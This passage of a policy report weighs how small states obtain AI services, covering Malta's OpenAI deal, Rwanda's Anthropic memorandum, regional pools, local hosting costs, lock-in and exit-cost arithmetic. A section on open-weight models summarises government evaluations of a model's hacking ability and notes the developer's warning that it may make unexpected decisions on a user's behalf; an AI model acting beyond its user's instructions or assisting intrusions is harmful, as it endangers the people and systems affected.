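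## Choosing between a company deal, a donor platform, a regional pool and local hosting

A ministry that has sorted its functions by risk knows how much control it needs, but still has to decide where to get each service. A translation tool could come from an AI company, a donor, a group of neighbouring states or a computer in the ministry's own building. These arrangements differ in price and quality, and even more in who pays after the first few years and who can end the service. The table describes the usual case for each.

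| | Company deal | Donor platform | Regional pool | Local hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free or cheap at first, then whatever the supplier charges | Low until the grant ends, then upkeep falls on the state | A share of the fixed cost, plus the cost of cooperating | High for the population, mostly because of staff |
| Quality | Usually the best models, weaker in small languages | Varies with the donor's design | Can suit local schools and laws, if members pay for it | Good for routine writing, weaker on the hardest tasks |
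| Speed | Months | Often years | Often years | Weeks for a small model, a year or more for a data centre |
| Control | Settings and contract terms | Shared with the donor and its contractor | A vote among members | The most, if staff can use it |
| Exposure to cut-off | The supplier and its government | The donor's budget, and the supplier too | Members who stop paying, and foreign suppliers of parts | Low for a downloaded model, higher for replacement chips |
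| Capacity left behind | People who can use the product | Project staff, who often leave | Shared specialists, if a permanent office employs them | Staff who can run and replace the system |

### Malta's year of ChatGPT Plus

Malta's deal with OpenAI took about seven months. The government announced a national AI course in its October 2025 budget, Maltese diplomats arranged contacts with OpenAI in Silicon Valley, and the programme opened on 16 May 2026. According to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026), citizens and residents aged 14 or over can take the free course, which lasts about two hours and is available in Maltese and English. The University of Malta developed it with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a state agency that also regulates technology. People who finish can choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, or Microsoft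 365 Personal, which includes the Copilot assistant.

In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the course and 15,839 finished it, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000, nearly 6% of the population, had finished. These figures do not show how many people still use their subscription, or what they use it for.

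The government has not disclosed what it pays. A year of ChatGPT Plus retails for $240, and The Next Web (2026) calculates that subscriptions for every resident would be worth about $130 million. The 32,000 people who had finished by November could claim subscriptions worth at most about $7.7 million, and OpenAI presumably charges Malta much less than retail.

The contract is also secret. When an opposition MP, Darren Carabott, asked for a copy to be put before parliament, the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused because it contained commercially sensitive information. He offered to let Carabott read it in confidence, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. That would be a weak check on the contract, since only one politician would read it and he could not repeat what it said, though the auditors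 of Mauritius's camera network were not given even confidential access to its contract.

Under the public terms for users in the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, the licence is free for 12 months from activation and revocable, and the state has no duty to renew it or pay for later periods. Subscriptions will therefore start to lapse in May 2027. The government could then pay again, leave users to pay for themselves, or let them drop back to the free version. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026) notes that neither Schembri nor OpenAI's representative, the former British chancellor George Osborne, addressed the second year at the launch.

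The same article quotes Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of a French AI company, who compares the offer to the free credits cloud companies used to win customers, "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". The comparison is only partly apt, because a cloud customer keeps its records and software with the supplier, whereas a Maltese user can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon. Malta would be locked in only if schools and offices rebuilt their lessons and procedures around ChatGPT.

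Emerging Europe also contrasts Malta with Estonia, which opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic before its school programme began. That is a little unfair to Malta, since its residents can choose Microsoft's Copilot, although Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. The more important dependence may be Malta's use of Copilot across its public service, which began in 2025 and got less attention. There, the supplier handles officials' work as well as citizens' questions.

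The public knows least about how the deal handles data. The full terms for processing and storing what Maltese users type, and any terms for training OpenAI's models on it, have not been published. Under OpenAI's ordinary terms, the company may train on ChatGPT Plus conversations unless the user switches this off, while its education and business versions exclude training by default. If Malta's subscriptions follow the ordinary Plus terms, OpenAI may train on a 14-year-old's conversations unless the child changes the setting. European data protection law applies in Malta and gives users there rights that people in small states elsewhere might lack.

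At its best, a company deal quickly gives people a good product for a purpose they could still pursue without it, and leaves the state with something of its own. In Malta, that is the course, which the university could teach with any chatbot. Such deals typically fail when the free period ends and nobody has budgeted for the next period.

### Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic

Rwanda, a comparison case because of its size, has let its supplier further into the work of government. Anthropic (2026) announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with the government on 17 February 2026. It covers support for the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths, and gives software teams across the government access to Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also confirms a November 2025 education deal for 2,000 Claude Pro licences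 for educators and AI training for public servants.

Rwanda pays nothing for the education part. Anthropic pays for the model, the African training company ALX provides the teaching, and the government contributes policy guidance and access to schools, according to the Ministry of Education's *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*. Trainees who finish get a year of access to Claude. At the retail price of $20 a month, 2,000 one-year subscriptions would cost $480,000, a large sum for a school budget but a small one for Anthropic.

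Less is public about the wider memorandum. Anthropic's summary and *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, both describe its aims, but neither gives the value of the credits that government developers receive, the rules for health data, or who pays once the free access ends. These terms matter more in Rwanda than in Malta. A teacher who loses Claude can plan lessons another way, but if a developer has built a clinic's appointment system around Claude, the health ministry must pay for continued access or somebody must rewrite the system.

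The education deal also set up a joint working group of ALX, Anthropic and the government, whose findings will inform the national policy on AI in education. Anthropic knows its own product best, so its advice may be useful, but it is also helping to shape the policy Rwanda will use to judge that product and those of its competitors.

The evidence on uptake comes mostly from the partners. Anthropic (2025) spoke of reaching hundreds of thousands of learners across Africa with Chidi, a study companion built on Claude that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The early figures were 1,100 conversations in two days, among ALX's own students in several countries. The three partners reported their first-year results on 30 November 2026, according to *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* (Whitehead, 2026). The education minister, Joseph Nsengimana,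 had promised to judge the pilot on measurable improvements. Because there were fewer places than teachers, Rwanda could have assigned them by lottery and, a year later, compared the classes of teachers who got a place with the classes of those who didn't. That comparison would be more convincing than any count of conversations.

Rwanda has also taken steps that make the deal safer. By the end of 2025, a separate programme with MIT had trained more than 5,000 teachers in general AI skills, according to the Ministry of Education's *In Rwanda, First Round of National Day of AI Training*, so more teachers learned about AI this way than through a particular product. In June 2026 the cabinet approved a national AI agency, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. The agency could become the permanent office that the Eastern Caribbean's e-government project never had.

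But the agency will have trouble finding specialists. The columnist Carl Mabuka, whose article allAfrica republished, needed someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. He found two people in Kigali who could do it, and neither had free time for the rest of the year. If Rwanda, with about 14 million people, has so few, a country of 100,000 should expect to have none.

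### Donor platforms and who picks the supplier

Donors pay for most of the Pacific's digital systems. According to Biometric Update's *Pacific Island Countries face fragile digital transformation push*, a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, names Australia, New Zealand, the United States, the European Union and China as the main funders. The report finds that these funders often neglect maintenance and local skills, and that trained staff leave for Australia and New Zealand. The Eastern Caribbean's regional e-government unit had a similar problem.

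At a summit in 2025, Australia's high commissioner pledged Papua New Guinea AU$1.5 million (about US$968,000) for cloud infrastructure and digital government systems, to be developed with the country's own technology department. Papua New Guinea has more than 10 million people, so the pledge comes to less than ten US cents per person. Biometric Update's report on the announcement does not name a cloud supplier or specify which government will choose one.

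An official in Port Moresby should ask for the answer in writing and ask about running costs, because a lack of operating money left Papua New Guinea's Huawei-built data centre barely usable. A grant for a cloud service only postpones that problem, because the monthly fees continue after the grant ends.

A funder may settle on a supplier before consulting a ministry. With a World Bank credit, the borrowing government normally runs a tender under the Bank's rules, as St Lucia did for its digital wallet, but Chinese state loans usually go to projects that Chinese firms will build. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI jointly announced a health partnership in Africa, worth $50 million according to a headline that allAfrica carried from Kigali's *The New Times*. The headline was a question about why the two had chosen Rwanda, so in this case the funder and the supplier picked the country.

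Governments can also shut out their own experts. Tonga's digital identity, TongaPass, uses MOSIP, an open-source identity platform from India that any country can adopt without a licence fee. The Carnegie report still questions the choice, because the prime minister's office made it before officials had debated which problem a national identity system should solve. Open-source software makes it easier for a state to change suppliers later, but the state still needs to have that debate first.

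The Maldives did more to involve the public. *South Asia’s smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (Shareef, 2026) reports that in May 2026 five institutions proposed 23 government uses of AI and residents voted on which to build first. The online vote counted for 30% of the score, alongside an expert jury and a live audience. It helped decide the order of work but not the choice of suppliers, and Shareef could find no final results or account of what has gone into service. A ministry could still use the same method to decide what to ask a donor for, before the donor makes its own suggestion.

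Donor platforms work best when the only obstacle is a large one-off cost, such as scanning paper land records or connecting an outer island, and the state can afford the upkeep. They typically fail when installation is cheap but the national budget never includes the upkeep. If a donor platform runs on a company's model, either the donor or the company can end it.

### Three regional pools

The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS) launched an AI-supported learning system in March 2026. It has six connected platforms for teachers, pupils and education officials in nine member states, according to ZIP FM's *OECS Launches AI-Powered Learning System to Transform Regional Education* (2026). These members include territories as well as independent states. The OECS's director general, Didacus Jules, said the system would let the region shape its own future in AI and education.

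The system belongs to the region and was built with open-source technology, so members should be able to change it without a vendor's permission. But this applies only to the application, which could still send every pupil's question to a model in the United States or run in an American company's data centre. ZIP FM's report of the launch doesn't name the funder, model or host, or give the number of pupils using the system. A ministry deciding whether to rely on it should ask for these details, and which office will still employ its maintainers in 2030. Schools are a sensible place for a pool because the islands prepare pupils for the same regional examinations and can share lessons.

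The Caribbean government cloud is much less advanced. In May 2023 ministers and senior officials met in Port of Spain, at an event that Trinidad and Tobago hosted with the Inter-American Development Bank and the Caribbean Telecommunications Union. The Jamaica Observer reported that they "agreed to consider" a regional cloud linking government data centres the countries already had or planned. The newspaper listed 11 countries, from Haiti, with more than 11 million people, to St Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000. The ministers and officials also agreed to set up a shared library of government-owned software, which would cost far less and need no common data centre.

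The 2023 commitment, as reported, did not specify the cloud's owner, budget or opening date, so a government cannot count the cloud as an option until it has seen a working service. Even then, a cloud made from national data centres would contain foreign chips and networking equipment and probably run foreign software. It would also connect centres of very different quality, so an attacker who got into the weakest might reach the others.

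LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is a working regional pool. It belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European Union's body for shared supercomputers, which paid about half the cost. A group of mostly Nordic and central European countries, including Estonia and Iceland, paid the rest. Half of the computing time goes to users from across Europe, and those countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. CSC, a Finnish state-controlled company, runs the machine. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with processors from AMD, so its most important parts are American.

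LUMI has been in use since 2022. Researchers and companies have used it to train open-weight models for Finnish and other Nordic and Baltic languages, which global companies had little reason to serve well. Iceland, with about 390,000 people, could not have bought such a machine, but its researchers can use a small part of LUMI through the pool.

But LUMI is a research machine. Users apply for time and their jobs wait in a queue, so it suits training a model over several weeks but not running a tax office's chat service, which has to answer within seconds all year. Its success is also hard to copy because Finland already had an experienced computing centre, cheap power and a cold climate, and the European Union paid half the cost. The Caribbean and the Pacific have neither a host like Finland nor a partner that reliably pays half. They could still copy LUMI's formula for dividing computing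 time, which lets a tiny member join for a small sum.

Regional pools typically fail by never opening, or by declining once outside funding ends, because each member hopes the others will pay. They work best when members need the same thing and a permanent body already exists to run the pool.

### What local hosting needs

A government that hosts a model itself needs enough chip memory to hold the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Engineers can store each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 30 billion parameters then takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card in an office workstation. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 1,400 gigabytes. A typical AI server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total, so K3 would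 need two servers.

Each of these servers has sold for roughly $300,000 and draws about 10 kilowatts. If cooling adds 50%, two of them running all year would use about 263,000 kilowatt-hours. At 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, a common price on islands that burn diesel, the electricity would cost about $92,000 a year. The state would also need spare machines for breakdowns, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe shortages of AI chips and memory.

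A small government can get by with much less. Suppose 500 officials each send 20 requests in an eight-hour day. That makes 10,000 requests, or about 21 a minute. If each takes 20 seconds to answer, about seven are in progress at any time, which one good server running a medium-sized model can handle.

Staff are the bigger expense. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people, allowing for leave and illness. They have to install security updates, watch for intruders, keep backups, test each new model and repair the connections to other systems. A service staffed only during office hours might need two or three people, if the ministry accepts that a fault on Friday evening will wait until Monday.

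Nvidia sells governments complete AI data centres that it says can be working in as little as 90 days in some cases, and it had led or supported them in 25 countries by June 2026, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). The local telephone company often runs the centre. Kazakhstan waited much longer for its first supercomputer because American export controls held up the Nvidia chips. Buying a complete centre also leaves the state dependent on Nvidia for spare parts, software and the next generation of machines.

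The large American cloud companies offer a middle option: they own the machines, but the customer gets extra controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Those promises would help Malta or Estonia, but a Caribbean or Pacific state would need to negotiate a similar one.

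### How far open-weight models trail

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared K3's hacking skills with those of the best closed models and published the results on 23 July 2026. In one of the two tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the model must turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target machine, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

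The other test simulates a company network that an attacker has to cross in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than these results suggest. K3's overall score is imprecise because it is based only on the 41 browser flaws. Closed suppliers have released stronger models since July, so the gap on tests like these may have widened again.

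These results are reassuring for most ministries. Hacking through a network takes many correct steps in a row, so small differences in skill add up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 32 steps about 52% of the time (0.98³²). At 93%, it completes them about 10% of the time. Drafting a letter or summarising a file takes few steps, and an official reads the result, so using a weaker model matters much less for these tasks. A cybersecurity team has more reason to want a closed model, but it also runs the greatest risk of being cut off.

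A ministry that runs an open-weight model has to write its own limits and filters, which a supplier would otherwise handle. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when testers asked, and Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so their answers may follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan, and a state that depends on Washington may come under pressure not to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume. No government can delete a copy that a ministry has already downloaded, but the copy will become outdated and the developer may not release a newer version.

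### Bhutan's plan and Vanuatu's lost network

Shareef describes how Bhutan, with fewer than 800,000 people, is pursuing independence in AI but will depend on foreign models at first. DHI InnoTech, part of the state's holding company, is building a national AI platform and connecting it to a national store of data. In the first phase, the platform will call outside companies' models over the internet. According to Shareef, a move to chips inside Bhutan depends on funding, and global cloud services will remain the fallback.

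This order of work is sensible if the designers keep the parts separate. Officials can find out which services people use before spending money on chips, and an application that reaches its model through a single connecting program can switch to a local model later by changing that program. The data store is a greater risk, because if the platform sends citizens' records to a foreign model in the first phase, switching to a local model will not retrieve them. Bhutan could use only public documents until it has its own machines. The plan's most likely failure is that the second phase never happens, which would leave a foreign-run service with a national name.

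A government can lose access to a system it controls, as happened in 2022 in Vanuatu, a country of a little over 300,000 people. In early November, days after a new government took office, attackers knocked out the state's network. Ministries lost their email, websites and shared files, and for weeks officials worked with paper, telephones and private email accounts. Australia sent specialists to help rebuild the network. No supplier had withdrawn a service and no foreign government had ordered a cut-off. Many departments lost access to their files even though they kept them on computers in their own offices, where no other state could reach them by court order.

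The attack shows that owning the machines helps only if somebody can defend and restore them. Albania's state-run services also went down in 2022. A foreign cloud would not necessarily have been safe, because attackers who steal a password can often use it on a cloud account too. Attacks are also getting cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public AI models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a large organisation, at about £65 for a full attempt. They add that the AI-run attacks seen so far have used familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. An office that cannot keep its email server updated should not yet add an AI server.

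### When each form fits, and why states mix them

A company deal suits work that the state could do without for a month, if users can switch products easily and the contract states the price for the years after the free period. A donor platform suits a large one-off cost, if the government runs the tender and the finance ministry has already budgeted for upkeep. A regional pool suits a task that is nearly the same in every member state, such as teaching for a shared examination, and the pool needs an existing office to run it. Local hosting suits sensitive functions that a modest model can handle, if the state can keep several trained staff.

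Few governments meet the conditions for any one of these forms across all their work, so they combine forms. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026) describes a large example, a planned supercomputer in India that Emirati money will pay for, and that will use American chips and keep its data under Indian law. India brought a huge market to the deal. A small state will seldom get such terms, but it can still use different suppliers for different layers or functions.

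In the invented state of 100,000 people, the education ministry might join a regional learning system, while other ministries translate notices with a company's model. The identity register would stay on national machines, which need staff whatever the state does about AI. Those staff could also keep a small open-weight model on a spare server for little extra money, and switch translation to it if the company's service stopped. Its translations would be rougher, but a translator already checks the notices.

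Each additional supplier costs money, and if its system needs a full review, that review takes an eighth of the technical regulator's year. A state this small can probably supervise at most one main service and one tested fallback for each important function.

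## Estimating the cost of leaving before signing

A fallback service protects a state only if the state can afford to move to it. Officials should estimate the cost of moving before they sign, while they still have more than one bidder and a high estimate can change their choice. This takes a spreadsheet and a few days. Rough figures are good enough because the estimate is mainly for comparing offers.

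### Where lock-in comes from

A ministry that uses an AI service for two years builds up conversations, corrections and logs on the supplier's computers. The supplier may let it export the text but not the record of which answers officials corrected. Many services also turn documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a computer search by meaning. Embeddings made for one search model do not work with another, so the ministry has to compute them again after a move, which is cheap if it kept the original documents.

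Links to other registers usually cost more to replace. To connect a chat service to the population register, a programmer writes software that logs in, checks what each user may see and handles errors, all for one supplier's interface. Changing suppliers means rewriting that software, and the office that owns the register has to approve it again.

The service also follows standing instructions, such as an order to quote the law before explaining it. Staff refine these by trial and error until one model follows them well, but another model may respond differently to the same words. If officials wrote tests that treat the first model's exact wording as the correct answer, a rival that gives the right answer in other words will fail. Clerks also learn which questions the service handles badly and work around them, and they lose the benefit of that knowledge when the model changes.

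Procurement rules can favour the incumbent too. A ministry can often renew a contract without a tender but must run a full one to replace the supplier. European Union law lets a public body buy additional equipment from its existing supplier without a tender if another supplier's products would be incompatible, though these contracts can normally last no more than three years.

A state must do some of the work of switching suppliers even if it stays, because suppliers retire their models. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws one. The ministry then has to test the replacement on its own cases, even though the supplier and the contract are the same. Leaving is therefore cheapest when a model is retired, since the state must pay for testing anyway.

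### Adding up the cost

The cost of leaving is the combined cost of exporting the data, rebuilding the links, re-testing on national cases, retraining staff, and running the old and new systems side by side until the new one is reliable. The figures below are invented examples for a service that costs $500,000 a year and serves 500 officials. The second column covers a state that prepared from the start for a move.

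| Item | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting data and logs | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Rebuilding links to four registers | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Re-testing on 2,000 national cases | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Retraining 500 officials for two days each | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Running both systems | $250,000 (six months) | $125,000 (three months) |
| **Cost of leaving** | **$1,200,000** | **$600,000** |

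The prepared state keeps copies of its data in a common format and sends all requests through one connecting program, so that each register needs only a small change. It also owns its test cases. If two officials each spend an hour per case agreeing on the right answers to 2,000 cases, the first round takes 4,000 hours, or 500 working days. In later rounds, staff only need to compare a model's answers with the agreed ones. At ten minutes a case, one person could do this in about 42 working days, just within a 60-day notice period.

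The unprepared state would have to do those 500 days of work during the move. That work would take the invented state's one technical officer two and a half years, so a small state should record the staff days needed as well as the cost in dollars.

### How much a supplier can overcharge

Suppose a rival offers the same service for less. The state can pay the cost of leaving now, or stay and pay a yearly overcharge, x, for n years. A payment next year is worth less than the same payment today, because the state could earn interest on the money in the meantime. At an interest rate r, the overcharges are together worth x × A in today's money, where A, the annuity factor, is (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r. If C is the cost of leaving, the state saves nothing by moving as long as x × A is smaller than C. The highest overcharge it will tolerate is therefore:

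x = C / A

Over five years at 5% interest, A is about 4.33. If leaving costs $1.2 million, x is about $277,000 a year. Dividing by five would give $240,000, which is too low because it ignores interest. If the state halves the cost of leaving, x also halves, to about $139,000.

| Cost of leaving | Years | Interest | Highest yearly overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 5 | 5% | $277,000 |
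| $0.6 million | 5 | 5% | $139,000 |
| $1.2 million | 5 | 10% | $317,000 |
| $1.2 million | 2 | 5% | $645,000 |

The last row covers a ministry that expects to need the service for only two more years. It has little time to recover the cost of moving, so it will tolerate a great deal before leaving. A government that plans one budget at a time behaves the same way.

Lowering the cost of leaving benefits the state even if it never leaves, because the supplier has less room to raise the price. If preparation costs $250,000 and could prevent up to $600,000 in overcharges over five years, in today's money, it pays for itself if the supplier would otherwise have charged about 42% of that maximum.

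A supplier may use much less than that. A company with a public price list can hardly raise the price for one small country, though it can withdraw a discount or answer that country's calls last. The supplier may also not know what leaving would cost its customer, which is a good reason to keep the estimate confidential.

Officials can use the same arithmetic to compare bids. Suppose supplier A charges $300,000 a year and would cost $1.2 million to leave, while supplier B charges $400,000 a year and would cost $400,000 to leave. If the state leaves after five years, A costs about $2.24 million in today's money and B about $2.05 million. If the state stays and neither supplier raises its price, A is about $433,000 cheaper over those five years. The choice depends on how long officials expect to keep the service, which they can debate openly.

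### Evidence that governments stay with their suppliers

The economist Shane Greenstein studied American federal agencies' purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s and early 1980s. Agencies tended to buy again from the same vendor, even after he allowed for other reasons the two might suit each other. Compatibility with their existing machines also affected their choice. The study is old and concerns hardware, but the buyers, like ministries, were public bodies under procurement rules.

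Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which finished an investigation of the cloud market in 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It also found technical and commercial barriers to switching. Some customers presumably stayed because they were satisfied, so the low switching rate alone cannot show how many stayed because of these barriers.

Estimates of the cost of leaving can differ widely, as they did in Munich. In 2003 the city decided to move its office computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, a free operating system, and by 2013 it had moved about 15,000. The city estimated the cost at about €23 million, against €34 million for staying with Microsoft. A Hewlett-Packard study commissioned by Microsoft estimated about €60 million for the same move, against €17 million for staying. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at a cost of roughly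 another €50 million.

Both sides in Munich had an interest in their figures, and so will any bidder. A ministry can therefore ask the incumbent and a rival to price the same move. The incumbent will tend to overstate the cost of leaving and the rival to understate it, so the true cost probably lies between their figures.

No small state is known to have published what it cost to leave an AI supplier, so the invented figures above cannot be checked against a real case. A "sovereign" cloud may not reduce that cost, because it may protect a ministry's files while the ministry's applications still depend on one company's software. Meinhardt and colleagues also point out that such clouds are more expensive and complicated to operate.

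### The expected loss from a cut-off

An access cut-off costs money even if the service comes back. The expected yearly loss is the probability of a cut-off that year, times the days lost, times the cost of each day. In June 2026 the American government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days. Suppose a cut-off wasted a little over three hours a day for each of 500 officials in the invented state. At $25 an hour, the state would lose about $40,000 a day. If the probability of a cut-off of the same length is 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 18 × $40,000, or $36,000 a year.

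The probability is by far the least reliable number in the estimate. One way to get 5% is to divide the one known order of this kind by 20 supplier-years, which is five large suppliers over the four years since ChatGPT's launch. If such orders arrive at random, this record is compatible with a yearly probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 28%, and so with an expected loss from under $1,000 to about $200,000. Officials could also argue for a lower figure because the June order left older models running, or a higher one because governments now know that such an order works.

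A range is therefore more useful than a single estimate. The second column of the next table assumes a 180-day cut-off, roughly the time an unprepared state might need to replace a service that never returns.

| Yearly probability | 18 days lost | 180 days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,200 | $72,000 |
| 5% | $36,000 | $360,000 |
| 20% | $144,000 | $1,440,000 |

A 1% chance of losing the service permanently costs twice as much, on average, as a 5% chance of losing it for 18 days. Donor-funded platforms are more exposed to permanent loss, because a funder that stops paying rarely resumes.

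Suppose a fallback costs $60,000 a year and shortens any cut-off to two days. It would save $640,000 in an 18-day cut-off, so it is worth buying if the yearly probability of such a cut-off is above about 9%. For a 180-day cut-off, the threshold is about 0.8%. Even if officials never agree on the probability, they may well agree on whether it is above these thresholds.

The average also understates the problem for a small treasury. If a cut-off happens, the state has to find $720,000 in that year's budget, not $36,000. The calculation doesn't suit functions that belong under national control, where a lost day may lead to deaths or leave a border unguarded.

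### When a free period ends

OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to American federal agencies for $1 per agency until 30 September 2026. Under a new agreement that runs to the end of 2028, agencies pay half price for what they use, with no minimum spending, according to Will (2026) in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. OpenAI also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. If a million employees each used $10 worth of ChatGPT a month at list prices, the agencies would pay $60 million a year.

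Anthropic replaced its own $1 offer to US federal agencies with 40% off usage (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). Google let its price of 47 cents per agency expire in November, then extended the deal (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026). Even the government's own shared AI platform has started to charge the agencies that use it (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026).

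In December, California, with nearly 40 million people, got half off usage and no per-user fee, Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*. California had sued OpenAI weeks earlier. A small state has far less purchasing power and may not get the same discount, but the terms are public and a ministry can ask for them.

There is no published price for extending Malta's free year of ChatGPT Plus. The simplest estimate is the whole population times the list price. Malta had 574,250 residents at the end of 2024, according to *World Population Day* (2025) from NSO Malta, the national statistics office. At the list price of $20 a month reported by Quartz, a year for everyone would cost about $138 million, a little more than The Next Web calculated.

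This is an upper limit, and the actual cost would almost certainly be far lower. Only people who finish the course qualify, some of them choose Microsoft's product or will stop using their subscription, and the government should get a discount. The table uses the numbers of applicants and finishers that Illum reported in November.

| Who gets a paid second year | Price | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
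| All 574,250 residents | List | $137.8 million |
| All 50,000 applicants | List | $12.0 million |
| The 32,000 who finished | List | $7.7 million |
| The 32,000 who finished | Half | $3.8 million |
| Half of those who finished | Half | $1.9 million |

The highest figure is about 70 times the lowest, and it could rise. According to NSO Malta's *World Population Day* (2026), Malta's population had grown to 588,254 by the end of 2025, which would raise the highest figure to about $141 million. OpenAI (2026) also expects citizens living abroad to take part. The finance ministry does not need a precise forecast, but it needs to decide before May 2027 which row, if any, it is willing to pay for.

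### Falling prices and long contracts

A state that fears a price rise may ask for a fixed price for five years. That protects it from a rise, but it can still overpay because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost falls by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, and by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later.

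*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall lower, at five- to tenfold a year, and cites other work that found annual drops of about threefold on one mathematics test and 25-fold on another. The full Epoch report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which is much like processing a benefit claim. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. A reader of their article, Nils H. Lehr, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so a subsidy may explain part of the fall. If he is right, prices could stop falling, or rise, when investors want their money back.

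The disagreement makes little difference to how much a ministry would overpay under a five-year fixed-price contract. Suppose $100,000 of the invented state's $500,000 a year pays for use of the model and the rest pays for support, security and links to registers. Over five years, the state pays $500,000 for the model. If the cost of the same performance fell fivefold each year, the five-year total would be about $125,000, and the state would overpay by about $375,000. If the cost fell 13-fold each year, the total would be about $108,000 and the overpayment about $392,000.

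The model's share of the bill matters much more. If the whole $500,000 a year paid for the model, the overpayment after a fivefold fall in the price of model use would be nearly $1.9 million. Officials should therefore ask bidders to price model use separately from everything else. A long-term fixed price is reasonable for support, because wages will not fall fivefold, but it is a bad deal for model use.

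According to Wilkinson, the analyst firm Gartner warns that paying only for use makes costs difficult to predict, because vendors do not explain clearly how they count and bill usage. Forrester, another analyst firm, says that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. In an office of 500, one programmer could use up the budget for everyone else. A monthly spending limit deals with most of this, but the service may then stop before the month ends.

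A state can secure supply for several years without fixing the price. The American agreement with OpenAI, for example, lasts until the end of 2028 and does not require agencies to buy anything. Its weakness is that the discount is a percentage off a list price that OpenAI sets, so the price can still rise. A contract with a minimum spend is riskier, because any amount the state would still owe after leaving adds to the cost of leaving, unless an exit clause cancels it.

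A state also benefits from a price fall only if it can move to the cheaper model. In the example, a fivefold fall after the first year would save $80,000 a year. The unprepared state would have to spend $200,000 on re-testing to get that saving, even if it kept the same supplier. The prepared state would spend $75,000 and recover it within a year.

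## Writing the contract and governing a shared platform

The prepared state could leave for half the price only because its supplier had to cooperate. A contract can require this, and the best time to ask for it is before signing, while the supplier still wants the state's business. The clauses below fit on a few pages, and neighbouring states can reuse most of one state's wording.

It is harder to know whether a clause will protect a ministry when it is needed. Some safeguards have been tested by events such as a cut-off, a bankruptcy, a war or a court dispute. Others have worked only in routine use, and several that governments value have never been tested.

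### Data, notice and time to move

An export clause obliges the supplier to hand over the state's documents, conversations, logs and corrections in a format that other software can read, such as plain text. The corrections matter most in an AI service, because officials would use them to test a replacement. The clause reduces lock-in, but it does little in a sudden cut-off, when the supplier may not respond. Having a copy sent to the state's own machines every month is much safer. This might take a programmer three days to set up and an hour a month to check that the files still open.

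When the United States froze foreign aid in 2025, the health ministries that ran their own copies of DHIS2 kept their records. A right to request a copy from a contractor under orders to stop work would have helped them much less.

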